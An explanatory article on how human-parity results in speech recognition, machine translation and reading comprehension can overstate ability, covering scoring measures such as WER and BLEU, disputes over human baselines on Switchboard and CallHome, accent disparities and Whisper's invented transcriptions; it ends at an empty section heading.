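# Why human-parity results on narrow language benchmarks can overstate what AI systems can do

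## What does it mean to say a machine matches humans on a language task?

Language technology researchers say a system has reached human parity when its score on a particular test equals the score people got, or when the difference is not statistically significant. Since 2016 they have reported such results for transcribing telephone conversations, translating news and answering questions about short texts.

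Each of these results concerns a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Each also depends on a human baseline, which is the score of particular people who worked under a particular procedure. Capability is broader because it covers what a system can do across the range of situations that a task's name suggests, and no single test measures that.

### What the tests ask of a system

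Automatic speech recognition is the task of turning a recording into the string of words spoken in it. The difficulty varies enormously with the size of the vocabulary, the quality of the recording, the speaker's accent and whom the speaker is addressing, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). People tend to slow down and articulate when they talk to a machine or read aloud, but not when they talk to each other, and conversation between people is the hardest speech to transcribe. The 2016 parity claim was about telephone conversation, which belongs to this hardest category.

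Machine translation takes a text in one language and produces a text in another with the same meaning. Translating word for word doesn't work. "He wrote a letter to a friend" comes out in Japanese in the order friend, to, letter, wrote, with no word for "he". A translator into German has to know whether a wall is inside a building (*Wand*) or outside it (*Mauer*). A system translating from Japanese or Chinese into English must supply pronouns that the original left out, so it has to identify who is doing what. The information it needs may be in an earlier sentence, but Jurafsky and Martin note that most translation tasks treat each sentence independently for simplicity.

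Reading-comprehension tests pair a passage with questions about it. The best known is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by having crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a segment of the passage, so a system only has to mark where the answer starts and stops. SQuAD uses two scoring rules: exact match, which accepts only an answer identical to a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. People scored 86.8% on F1, while the simple statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built as a first attempt scored 51.0%.

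### The encoder-decoder model

The standard design for machine translation is the encoder-decoder model, a neural network that turns an input sequence into vectors (lists of numbers) and then generates an output sequence from them, one unit at a time.

The system first encodes the source sentence. It cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the encoder computes a vector for each one. The vector depends on both the token and the neighbouring words, so "bass" gets a different vector in a sentence about fishing than in one about a jazz band.

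Early neural translation models encoded the whole sentence as one vector of fixed length, so forty words had to fit in the same space as four. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck, and translation quality did fall steeply as sentences grew longer. In one of their examples, an older model started a long sentence correctly but then translated "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital" into French that meant "based on his state of health".

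Their remedy was attention. Before the decoder produces each output word, a small network compares the decoder's current state with the vector at every source position and gives each position a score. The system converts the scores into weights α that add up to 1, and uses them to mix the source vectors h into a single context vector c:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The weights change with every output word. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*, the weight for *zone* fell on "Area", two words further along. To translate "the man", it had to spread the weight over both words, because the French for "the" (*le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*) depends on the noun. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score (a measure explained below) from 17.8 to 26.8, and quality no longer dropped on long sentences.

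In the last step, the decoder generates the translation. It uses the context vector and the words already produced to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system adds a likely token to the output and repeats this until it produces an end-of-sentence marker. In practice, it usually keeps several partial translations at once, a method called beam search, because a likely first word can lead to an unlikely sentence. During training, the developers adjust the whole network to make the human translations in a large collection of sentence pairs more probable.

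The 2016 speech system that Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) described in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* combined several networks that scored sounds with separate ones that scored word sequences. It was not an encoder-decoder model, although many later speech recognisers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, are. The Chinese-English system that Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) presented in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* was also an encoder-decoder model. They point out that when a system generates text word by word, an early error feeds into everything after it.

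### Scoring a transcript

The usual measure for speech recognition is word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript made by a person and finds the smallest number of changes that would account for the differences. With S substituted words, D deleted words, I inserted words and N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A sentence from a TED talk, which Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, use as an example, runs: "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." It has twelve words. One commercial recogniser left out "not" and so reversed the meaning of the second half. That is one deletion in twelve words, a WER of 8.33%. Had it left out "the" instead, nobody would have been misled, and the WER would still have been 8.33%. A second recogniser got every word right but put "Uh, well" at the front. Two insertions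 make 16.67%, so by WER the harmless transcript is twice as bad as the one with the reversed meaning. (Scoring programs often strip out "uh" before they count, which would turn this particular case into a tie.)

This may mostly average out over thousands of sentences, but not always. On Mandarin lessons and TED talks, Gu and colleagues found that the first recogniser made fewer errors overall, 9.64% against 11.13%, but slightly more errors that changed the meaning, 3.60% against 3.42%. The second gap is too small to support a firm conclusion, because a language model judged which errors mattered, and it agreed with human judges well but imperfectly. Researchers have long wanted a measure that counts important words for more, but according to Jurafsky and Martin, they have had trouble agreeing on one that suits every use.

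### Scoring a translation

A transcript has more or less one right answer. A sentence has many good translations, and this makes scoring much harder.

The cheap solution is to measure how much the system's translation overlaps with a human translator's reference translation. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *Bleu* (2002), was for years the usual measure. The program calculates the proportion of the system's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for its runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the result if the translation is shorter than the reference.

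Suppose the reference translation is "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday". The output "The committee approved the proposal on Monday" reverses the decision, but it matches 6 of 7 words, 4 of 6 two-word runs, 2 of 5 three-word runs and 1 of 4 four-word runs, for a BLEU score of 0.49 out of 1. "On Monday the panel turned down the plan" is a fair translation, but it scores 0 because it shares no three-word run with the reference. BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, so one such sentence does not reduce a system's score to 0, and *Machine Translation Evaluation* (Papineni, 2002) reported a correlation of 0.99 with human judgments for Chinese-English. Still, a measure that separates poor translations from good ones can be of little use for comparing good ones. Hassan and colleagues call comparison with a reference nearly useless for translations of human or near-human quality,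 and Jurafsky and Martin recommend overlap scores mainly for checking changes to a single system.

A parity claim in translation therefore needs human raters. They judge adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency (how natural the result is), either on a scale or by choosing between two versions. In direct assessment, a rater sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100. Some raters are harsher than others, so researchers commonly standardise the scores before averaging them. The field still treats human judgment as the deciding measure. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the provisional result of a yearly competition between translation systems, relied on automatic measures and warned that a more reliable human evaluation would replace it. The task description for the following year's round, WMT (2026), again provides for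 human evaluation.

Hassan and colleagues say a machine has reached parity when there is no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of its translations and of human ones. They stress that a system can meet this definition and still make mistakes. A system can also meet it because the ratings are too few or too noisy to reveal a difference that exists.

### The claims

The results that drew most attention came within a few years of each other:

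- **2016, conversational speech.** Xiong and colleagues, at Microsoft, reported error rates of 5.8% and 11.0% on two sets of telephone calls. Professional transcribers had 5.9% and 11.3%. (These are the figures in the report's revision of February 2017.)
- **January 2018, reading.** Microsoft (2018) announced that its R-NET system had reached 82.650% exact match on SQuAD, just above the human score of 82.304%.
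- **2018, Chinese-English news.** Hassan and colleagues, also at Microsoft, reported that raters' scores put their system level with professional translators.
- **From 2019, test suites.** GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and its successor SuperGLUE each combine several language tasks. GLUE's creators had thought solving it "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". It reached saturation within a year, meaning that the best systems scored too near the top for the test to separate them, as Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, recount. By the time they wrote, models also stood above humans on SuperGLUE.

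### From a score to an ability

In a January 2018 blog headline, Microsoft said its new system could answer questions about a document "as well as a person". The headline was based on a lead of about a third of a percentage point on one set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Getting from that result to the headline takes two inferences, and concluding that machines have mastered language takes a third.

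Inferring from a score how well a system does the task assumes that the test items are a fair sample of the task, that the scoring rule penalises the errors that matter to users, and that the human baseline reflects what competent people can do. The missing "not" casts some doubt on the second assumption. Hassan and colleagues were careful to say that their result holds relative to one set of human translations and does not automatically extend to other subjects or language pairs. Microsoft itself later acknowledged that reading systems like R-NET did less well on specialised documents.

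Inferring an ability from success on a task named after it also requires assuming that a system could not do the task well without that ability. Suppose a question begins with "When" and the passage contains a single date. A program can answer correctly by returning that date, without processing the rest of the passage. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Kiela and colleagues argue that benchmarks commonly contain unintended statistical regularities that make them easier than a true test of the ability would be. They also doubt that SQuAD's format, in which answers are copied from the passage, represents even the narrower task of answering questions about a given text. These are questions of construct validity, which is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

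Inferring general language ability from one ability assumes that language abilities occur together. In people they mostly do. Someone who can transcribe a phone call accurately can almost always say what it was about and could have joined in, so an employer who tests a typist has no reason to check those abilities separately. The 2016 speech system, however, only produced strings of words. GLUE and SuperGLUE were designed to supply the missing evidence by testing several abilities together, but in 2021 Kiela and colleagues thought that the winning models were still far from human-like command of language. The assumption is much more plausible for the large language models of 2026, since one model translates, answers questions and holds a conversation, but how far it holds for them needs to be tested.

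Arguments from failure need the same kind of support. To conclude from a wrong answer that a system lacks an ability, one has to assume that the item was fair, that people would have got it right, and that nothing else, such as an odd format or a garbled input, explains the error.

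## How did speech recognition reach the human error rate?

The recordings behind Microsoft's 2016 claim come from two collections of telephone calls, Switchboard and CallHome. According to Xiong and colleagues, Texas Instruments recorded Switchboard in 1990 and 1991 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its callers are strangers discussing an assigned topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used 20 calls from each collection for an evaluation in 2000, and each set of 20 has a little over 21,000 words.

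For a long time, machines were very bad at recognizing conversational speech. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996, technology that got fewer than 5% of words wrong on read speech got more than 45% wrong on Switchboard. When Microsoft announced its result, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum wrote in a comment on Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) that he had once expected the problem to take forty or fifty years. He had also thought that no machine could do it without first analysing grammar and meaning, but Microsoft's system did no syntactic analysis.

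### The human score

Researchers used to quote 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard. Xiong and colleagues traced this number to a "personal communication" with no supporting data, so they measured the rate themselves.

Microsoft was already sending dozens of hours of speech to a commercial transcription vendor every week. One week the team included the NIST calls without comment. As usual, one worker typed a transcript from scratch and a second listened again and corrected it. The human error rates measured this way were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome.

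The transcribers heard the same clips as the system, each a short sentence or fragment from one side of the call. Separating the two voices made the work easier, but a mumbled answer is harder to catch if you haven't heard the question. Before scoring, the team adjusted the vendor's transcripts to match NIST's conventions. Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on the project, admit in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that they did this partly by trial and error, and that it amounted to cheating in the humans' favour.

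### The system's score

A recogniser of this kind looks for the word sequence w that is most probable given the audio a. In the later stage of training, Xiong and colleagues adjusted the acoustic networks to increase this quantity for the correct transcripts:

P(w | a) = P(w) P(a | w) / Σ P(w′) P(a | w′)

The sum runs over the competing word sequences w′. An acoustic model supplies P(a | w), an estimate of how well the sounds fit the words. A language model supplies P(w), an estimate of how likely people are to say those words in that order. "To", "too" and "two" fit the same sound equally well, so the choice among them depends on the language model.

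The team trained several acoustic networks on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech. Some were convolutional, which detect patterns within a short window of sound. Others were recurrent, which process sound in sequence and carry information from step to step. Each network, with a simple language model, produced up to 500 candidate transcripts for a stretch of speech, and stronger language models then rescored them. The system lined up the candidates from all the networks word by word and took a weighted vote at each position. The team chose the networks and their weights using a separate set of calls from a 2002 evaluation, so it did not tune the vote on the test calls.

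No single network matched the transcribers. Stolcke and Droppo reported individual error rates of 6.4% to 7.7% on Switchboard and 12.2% to 17.0% on CallHome. Combining the networks' outputs by vote lowered the rates to 5.8% and 11.0%. On Switchboard, the combined system made about 21 fewer errors than the transcribers in 21,400 words. Standard tests showed no statistically significant difference between the system and the transcribers. This result meets the definition of parity, but it doesn't support the abstract's statement that the system "edges past the human benchmark".

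### Equal totals, different errors

Xiong and colleagues also broke the totals down by type of error. The figures are percentages of the words in the reference transcript. (Because of small discrepancies in the report, they do not add up exactly to the headline totals.)

| | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, system | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Switchboard, people | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
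| CallHome, system | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| CallHome, people | 4.1 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

On CallHome, human transcribers left out about twice as many words as the system, while the system wrote a wrong word about one and a half times as often as they did. The transcribers most often left out "I" (73 times) and "and" (59 times). Xiong and colleagues suggest that transcribers prefer not to write down what they are unsure of, or that they are under pressure to work quickly.

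Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, reanalysed the same transcripts and found statistically significant differences between people and the system in deletions and substitutions. On CallHome, the system inserted content words, such as nouns and main verbs, about three times as often as people did, and misrecognised them 1.8 times as often. People more often missed small conversational words such as "um", "uh-huh" and "well", leaving out more than 13% of them. Mansfield and colleagues think the system's more even balance of insertions and deletions comes from tuning it to minimise word error rate.

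They could not reproduce the published totals, because Microsoft had not described its text cleaning in detail. With their own cleaning, the error rate on CallHome was 12.9% for the system and 14.0% for people. Two of their three significance tests still found no significant difference in the totals, and the third found a difference in the system's favour. So for these transcripts, the parity result does not depend on how Microsoft cleaned the text.

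The system mistook hesitations for acknowledgments much more often than people did. It transcribed "uh" or "um" as "uh-huh" or a similar acknowledgment 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, compared with 5 and 4 times for the human transcribers. A speaker says "uh" to keep the turn while looking for words, while a listener says "uh-huh" to let the other person carry on. If someone answers "uh" when asked whether a cheque arrived, transcribing it as "uh-huh" turns a hesitation into a yes.

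The reverse error never appears in the counts, but only because the team deleted all hesitations from the system's output before scoring. NIST's rules make hesitations optional, so including them could only have added errors. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the confusion came from inconsistent labels in the training transcripts, many of which people had typed quickly. Stolcke and Droppo's explanation is that human listeners use intonation and the course of the conversation to tell the sounds apart, while the system had no model of the dialogue. Both explanations may be right. The confusion added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

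In other respects, the system's errors resembled those people made. Stolcke and Droppo found that the system and people tended to have trouble with the same speakers, with correlations of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. They also ran a game at a speech-processing conference in 2017, in which players saw the reference transcript of an utterance next to the human and system versions and had to pick out the human one. Players chose correctly in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. They saw one utterance at a time and heard no audio, so they could not notice errors that are apparent only from the rest of the call or the recording.

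An average over a whole test can also hide high error rates for individual speakers. The system assumed that each side of a call had one speaker. On two sides of CallHome calls, a second person also spoke, and the system's error rates for those second speakers were 37.5% and 64.7%. They said too little to affect the overall error rate much.

### IBM measures people again

A human error rate of 5.9% seemed high to researchers at IBM, which had a competing system, because the old figure was 4%. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) therefore commissioned new transcripts of the same calls from the vendor Appen. Three transcribers worked independently, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked each result. Appen picked all four for the quality of their past work and familiarised them with the conventions of the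 reference transcripts. For every minute of audio, the first pass took 12 to 14 minutes and the check took nearly two more.

| Error rate (%) | Switchboard, unchecked | Switchboard, checked | CallHome, unchecked | CallHome, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Transcriber 2 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Transcriber 3 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

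IBM's new system had an error rate of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome. Saon and colleagues concluded that nobody had reached human parity on either half of the test. They thought parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

The 5.1% error rate that IBM (2017) presented as human parity in its press release came from Transcriber 2, the best of three people. Saon and colleagues identified the best by scoring all three on the test itself. Transcriber 2 had the lowest error rate in every column, so luck is unlikely to fully explain the result. But the three averaged 5.3% after checking, only 0.2 points below IBM's system, and the system did slightly better than Transcriber 1.

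On CallHome, even the weakest unchecked transcript had an error rate of 8.7%, well below those of both companies' systems, so people did better than the machines whether one takes the best person or the average. That rate was also 2.6 points lower than the rate for Microsoft's vendor. Most of the gap with the vendor came from omissions. IBM's best transcriber dropped "I" 20 times, while the vendor dropped it 73 times. Stolcke and Droppo think one reason may be that IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation, which would have helped them get used to unfamiliar voices and vocabulary.

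### Voices the system already knew

Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. If the acoustic model has learned those speakers' voices, its score will overstate how well it recognizes people it has never encountered, and the human transcribers had no such preparation. Saon and colleagues considered their system's average error rate over six test sets, about 8%, more realistic than its 5.5% on Switchboard.

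Stolcke and Droppo checked whether the overlap had helped Microsoft's system. Its average error rate was 5.9% for the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. The human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, 6.0% against 7.7%, so the four new speakers were apparently harder to understand. This is a good argument against a large effect, but four speakers are too few to rule out a small one, which would be enough to erase a lead of 0.1 points.

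### How hard should the people try?

Microsoft had a reasonable case for its baseline. It wanted the error rate of trained professionals doing their normal job, so it didn't tell them about the experiment. Stolcke and Droppo count 12 to 18 listening passes in IBM's procedure and ask where such effort should stop. Hiring more transcribers, or letting them confer, would probably lower the human error rate again.

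Earlier measurements on a similar set of calls support them. Very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. Zayats, Tran and colleagues report in *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) that 95% of the disagreements among the careful transcribers were judgment calls, for example over contractions or rapid speech. When careful transcribers disagree, often neither transcript is clearly right.

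The vendor's score is therefore a fair standard for a company deciding whether software could replace the transcripts it buys. It is a poor standard for judging Microsoft's claim, in its October 2016 announcement, that its technology recognised the words in a conversation "as well as a person does", because IBM's transcribers made far fewer errors on CallHome than the vendor's.

The journal version of the Microsoft paper, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, is more careful. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues kept the error rates of the original report but changed "Achieving" in the title to "Toward". In the abstract, they changed "the human error rate" to "a human error rate" for commercial bulk transcription, and concluded that speech recognition systems with enough matching training data are "approximating" human parity.

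By August 2017 Microsoft had accepted the stricter standard and announced a new system with an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard. The team had added another acoustic network and let the language model use the entire history of a call to predict what would come next. This gave the system some of the context that IBM's transcribers had and Microsoft's vendor did not. The announcement included no result for CallHome, where the human error rate was 6.8%.

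*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) correctly reports error rates of 5.9% for Microsoft's human transcribers and 5.8% for Microsoft's system, but then gives 5.8%, the system's rate, as the rate that human transcribers can reach.

### Errors in the answer key

In 2016, a Language Log reader asked who had made the perfect transcript if professionals get 5.9% of the words wrong. Other people had made it, and it contained errors. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) commissioned a linguist to check the Switchboard reference transcripts against the audio. Most of the corrections were to contractions, because a conversion script had expanded all of them, changing "I'm" to "I am" even when the speaker had said "I'm".

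Correcting the transcripts lowered the error rates of six recognisers by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points. Microsoft and IBM had been arguing over a difference of 0.8 points, between 5.9% and 5.1%. Because the corrections helped some recognisers more than others, they might also have changed how people and machines ranked in 2016 and 2017.

Systems had improved considerably by the time Faria and colleagues did this work. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported error rates of 5.0% on Switchboard and 10.0% on CallHome with 300 hours of training data. They thought their best results were practically at the limit of the benchmark. Using the corrected references and some further changes to the scoring, Faria and colleagues measured an error rate of 2.3% for an IBM research system on Switchboard. The two best commercial transcription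 services, which used human transcribers, had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84%.

The IBM system had the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into utterances, and its developers acknowledged that most of the speakers were in the training data and that they had optimised settings on the test set. Cutting the calls the same way improved the other five recognisers by at most 1.3 points, so it probably doesn't account for a two-point lead. On Switchboard, a machine had therefore overtaken ordinary professional transcribers by a margin much harder to dispute than the 21-word margin of 2016. Faria and colleagues did not rescore CallHome, the half of the test on which IBM's transcribers had been furthest ahead.

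## Does the speech result hold for other speakers and settings?

The telephone test was easy in some respects, because each caller spoke English into a handset a few centimetres away and the two sides of the call arrived on separate channels. Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) accept in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* that recognisers equal or beat people on close-microphone recordings like these, but they consider conversation across a room a much harder problem.

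### One voice in noise

For a single English speaker in background noise, the best recognisers now do better than people. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 listeners to transcribe sentences mixed with noise, some of it louder than the voice. The listeners could pause and replay the recordings. Their error rate was 14.4%, compared with 5.9% for OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 Turbo and 5.0% for Nvidia's Parakeet. Both recognisers also did better than the listeners on clean recordings. People and the newer recognisers made more errors when software had removed noise from the noisy recordings.

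The listeners came from diverse backgrounds, so weak English might explain part of the gap. But Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff (2024) got a similar result with native British listeners, according to the University of Zurich press release *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. Whisper large-v3 significantly outperformed these listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it tied with them. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, found that Whisper also equalled or beat listeners on noisy speech from second-language speakers.

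The result depends heavily on which recogniser is tested. In de Oliveira and colleagues' experiment, two older models, wav2vec2 and QuartzNet, had error rates of 29.8% and 41.8% in noise, far higher than the listeners'. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports error rates above 80% in heavy noise and concludes that current AI systems cannot do what human listeners do. However, its experiment covered only one recogniser and nine volunteers, and some of its human figures came from earlier studies. This is too little evidence to support a conclusion about current systems in general.

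People keep an advantage under some other kinds of distortion. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) simulated damaged emergency-radio transmissions, and listeners did significantly better than Google's recogniser at every level of damage. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) measured how much noise Whisper and human listeners could tolerate before they missed half the words. For German speech in echoing rooms, Whisper needed a signal-to-noise ratio at least 5.9 decibels higher than people did. In English, the largest model performed like a mildly hearing-impaired person on unpredictable sentences, but the researchers estimate that it can beat people with normal hearing on American English without echo.

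### Distant microphones and several voices

The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, covered 86 systems by 27 March 2026 (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*). The best average WER on short English clips was 5.42%, and the tenth best was 6.05%. The clips come from sources such as audiobooks, TED talks, company earnings calls and meetings.

In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) ran several of the same recognisers on 129 office meetings and two dinner parties, using audio from a single microphone some distance from the speakers. The table compares their results with the leaderboard's.

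| WER (%) | Short clips | Long recordings | Office meetings | Dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 6.2 | 8.3 | 31.9 | 39.9 |
| Nvidia Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 32.7 | 48.4 |

The two teams cleaned the text differently before scoring, but that can't plausibly explain a fivefold difference. Most of the errors in the last two columns are omitted words. On the dinner-party recordings, Deepgram's Nova-3 left out 79% of the words. Vispute and colleagues work for a company with a competing product, but that product's recogniser did not come first on this measure.

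Better equipment helps a lot. The CHiME challenges are contests in recognising speech in everyday surroundings. Entrants to the seventh and eighth could use many microphones, and most combined several recognisers. Cornell and colleagues report that the best systems had an error rate of around 11% on office meetings, but still above 30% on the harder of two sets of dinner parties. The measure used is stricter than plain WER because it also counts a correctly recognised word as an error if the system assigns it to the wrong speaker or places it too far from when it was spoken.

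Overlapping speech causes much of the difficulty. In *Who Spoke What When?*, Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026) report that, with one microphone in an office meeting, a specialised system called DiCoW had an error rate of 29.0% on utterances that overlapped with someone else's and 7.8% on the rest. By the paper's counts, segments with overlap contained three quarters of the words and about 90% of the errors. Tawara and colleagues compare that 90% with the segments' 32% share of all segments, which makes the effect look larger than it is. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, had an error rate of 39.1%, against 23.2% for DiCoW, even when the scoring ignored Gemini's timing mistakes.

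In one task of the ninth CHiME challenge, up to eight people around a table held up to four conversations at once. Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025), in *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, report that recognisers using only sound had error rates above 100%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. Adding video of the speakers' faces lowered the rate to 49.9%. The second-placed team, Klement, Polok and colleagues (2026), in *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge*, reached 33.7% on the development recordings.

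None of these meeting and dinner-party results includes a human error rate on the same audio. The annotators who wrote the reference transcripts for the ninth challenge had a separate microphone and phone video for each speaker, while the systems had one camera and its microphone in the middle of the table. A person limited to that recording would miss words too. So the 33.7% error rate means the system's transcripts are poor, but it doesn't measure how far the system is behind a human listener.

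### Accents, dialects and unfamiliar voices

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the systems had trouble with pronunciation rather than with grammar or vocabulary. However, the two groups' interviews came from different collections, so differences in recording could have contributed to the gap.

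*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) describes how speakers of African American English often drop the last consonant of a cluster, which causes errors because "cold" can sound like "coal". An earlier study of Pacific Northwest dialects found that this was the most frequent source of dialect-related errors for these speakers.

Studies since 2020 have also found large gaps. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) examined conversations between nurses and patients in home healthcare. Amazon's general-purpose recogniser had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review of the field. These recordings differ too much from the 2020 interviews for a comparison of the results to show a trend. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally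 Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that recognition errors made African American users feel that the technology was not made for people like them.

Error rates for African American speakers have probably fallen, at least for the best systems. The leaderboard's test of long recordings includes interviews from the collection that supplied the Black speakers in the 2020 study. The best system has an average error rate of 7.3% across that collection and three others. Even if all its errors were in these interviews, its error rate on them would be below 30%. But this average can't show whether the gap between Black and white speakers has closed, because the interviews have no matching white group.

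Accent and noise can also combine. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested recognisers for financial voice assistants on British accents. The overall error rate was 6.0% on clean recordings, 11.8% with noise, 20.0% with overlapping speech and 28.6% with several kinds of interference at once. One version of the Qwen3-ASR recogniser did disproportionately badly on Scottish speakers.

*Talking to Robots* (2025), which tested recognisers on groups including children and older people, notes that training data usually cover only a narrow range of voices and noise. Speech disorders are an extreme case, but many of these voices are also hard for people to understand. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns a Czech speaker with dysarthria, a disorder of the control of the speech muscles. Eight strangers who transcribed the recordings made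 more character errors than there were characters in the reference. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged a character error rate of 71%. The best of them, at 42%, still did significantly better than a recogniser adapted to this speaker. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* reports a pilot with three patients. Whisper beat most untrained listeners for one patient but did worse than all of them on another's sentences. The listeners were not native English speakers, so the comparison probably favours Whisper.

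### Other languages

Outside English, the leaderboard covers only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Scribe v2 averages a 2.67% error rate on them, mostly on recordings of people reading aloud. All five are major languages with plenty of recorded speech, so this result is little evidence of how well the system handles languages with less.

Meta's Omnilingual ASR accepts more than 1,600 languages. According to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), noise did not hurt its accuracy more in languages with little training data than in others. That is encouraging, but establishing parity would require human scores in each language. Two studies that compare Whisper with human listeners in languages other than English are less favourable. Hoffner and colleagues found that switching from English to German reduced Whisper's noise tolerance by 4.9 decibels. For Arabic in noise, *Mapping ASR systems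 onto the human auditory spectrum* gives error rates that add up to 44% for Whisper, 37% for sighted listeners with normal hearing and 21% for blind listeners.

### Words nobody said

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined Whisper transcripts of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The team judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or included made-up facts about someone. Inventions were more common for people whose speech contained longer silences.

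Whisper's encoder-decoder design helps explain why it can write text during a silence. The design doesn't force each word to correspond to a stretch of sound. When the audio is silent, it provides almost no evidence for any particular word, but the decoder still has to choose an output. The choice then depends mostly on the words already written and on which words tended to follow each other in the training transcripts. If a marker for silence or for the end of the text is not the most probable output, the decoder writes a word. That word makes a fitting next word more likely, and a whole sentence can follow.

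The older wav2vec2 has no such decoder and instead labels successive slices of audio with letters. In the hardest conditions of Patman and Chodroff's experiment, it often produced gibberish. Whisper tended to write grammatical sentences with completely wrong information in the gaps, while people were more likely to write fragments. A reader will notice gibberish or a gap but may well believe Whisper's fluent sentences.

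The same difference appeared in the Arabic test, where Whisper left out 7% of the words and inserted 19%, while sighted listeners left out 19% and inserted 6%.

The problem persists in recent tests. De Oliveira and colleagues found that Whisper models inserted more words than the other recognisers in strong noise. Sometimes they kept repeating a phrase, which in the worst case produced nearly 22 errors for every word spoken. The team capped each recording's error rate at 100% before averaging so that a few such failures wouldn't dominate the results. The cap is sensible, but it gives a transcript full of invented text the same score as an empty one.

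Even without a cap, an average WER can hide rare inventions. Suppose a test has 1,000 clips of 20 words each, and a recogniser adds a ten-word sentence to ten of them. Those 100 extra errors in 20,000 words raise WER by only half a percentage point. Many tests also leave out the silences where inventions are most likely. Cornell and colleagues note that widely used benchmarks often supply recordings already divided into stretches of speech, which makes the results too optimistic. WER can't be calculated for a clip of pure silence, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

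### The same error rate with different consequences

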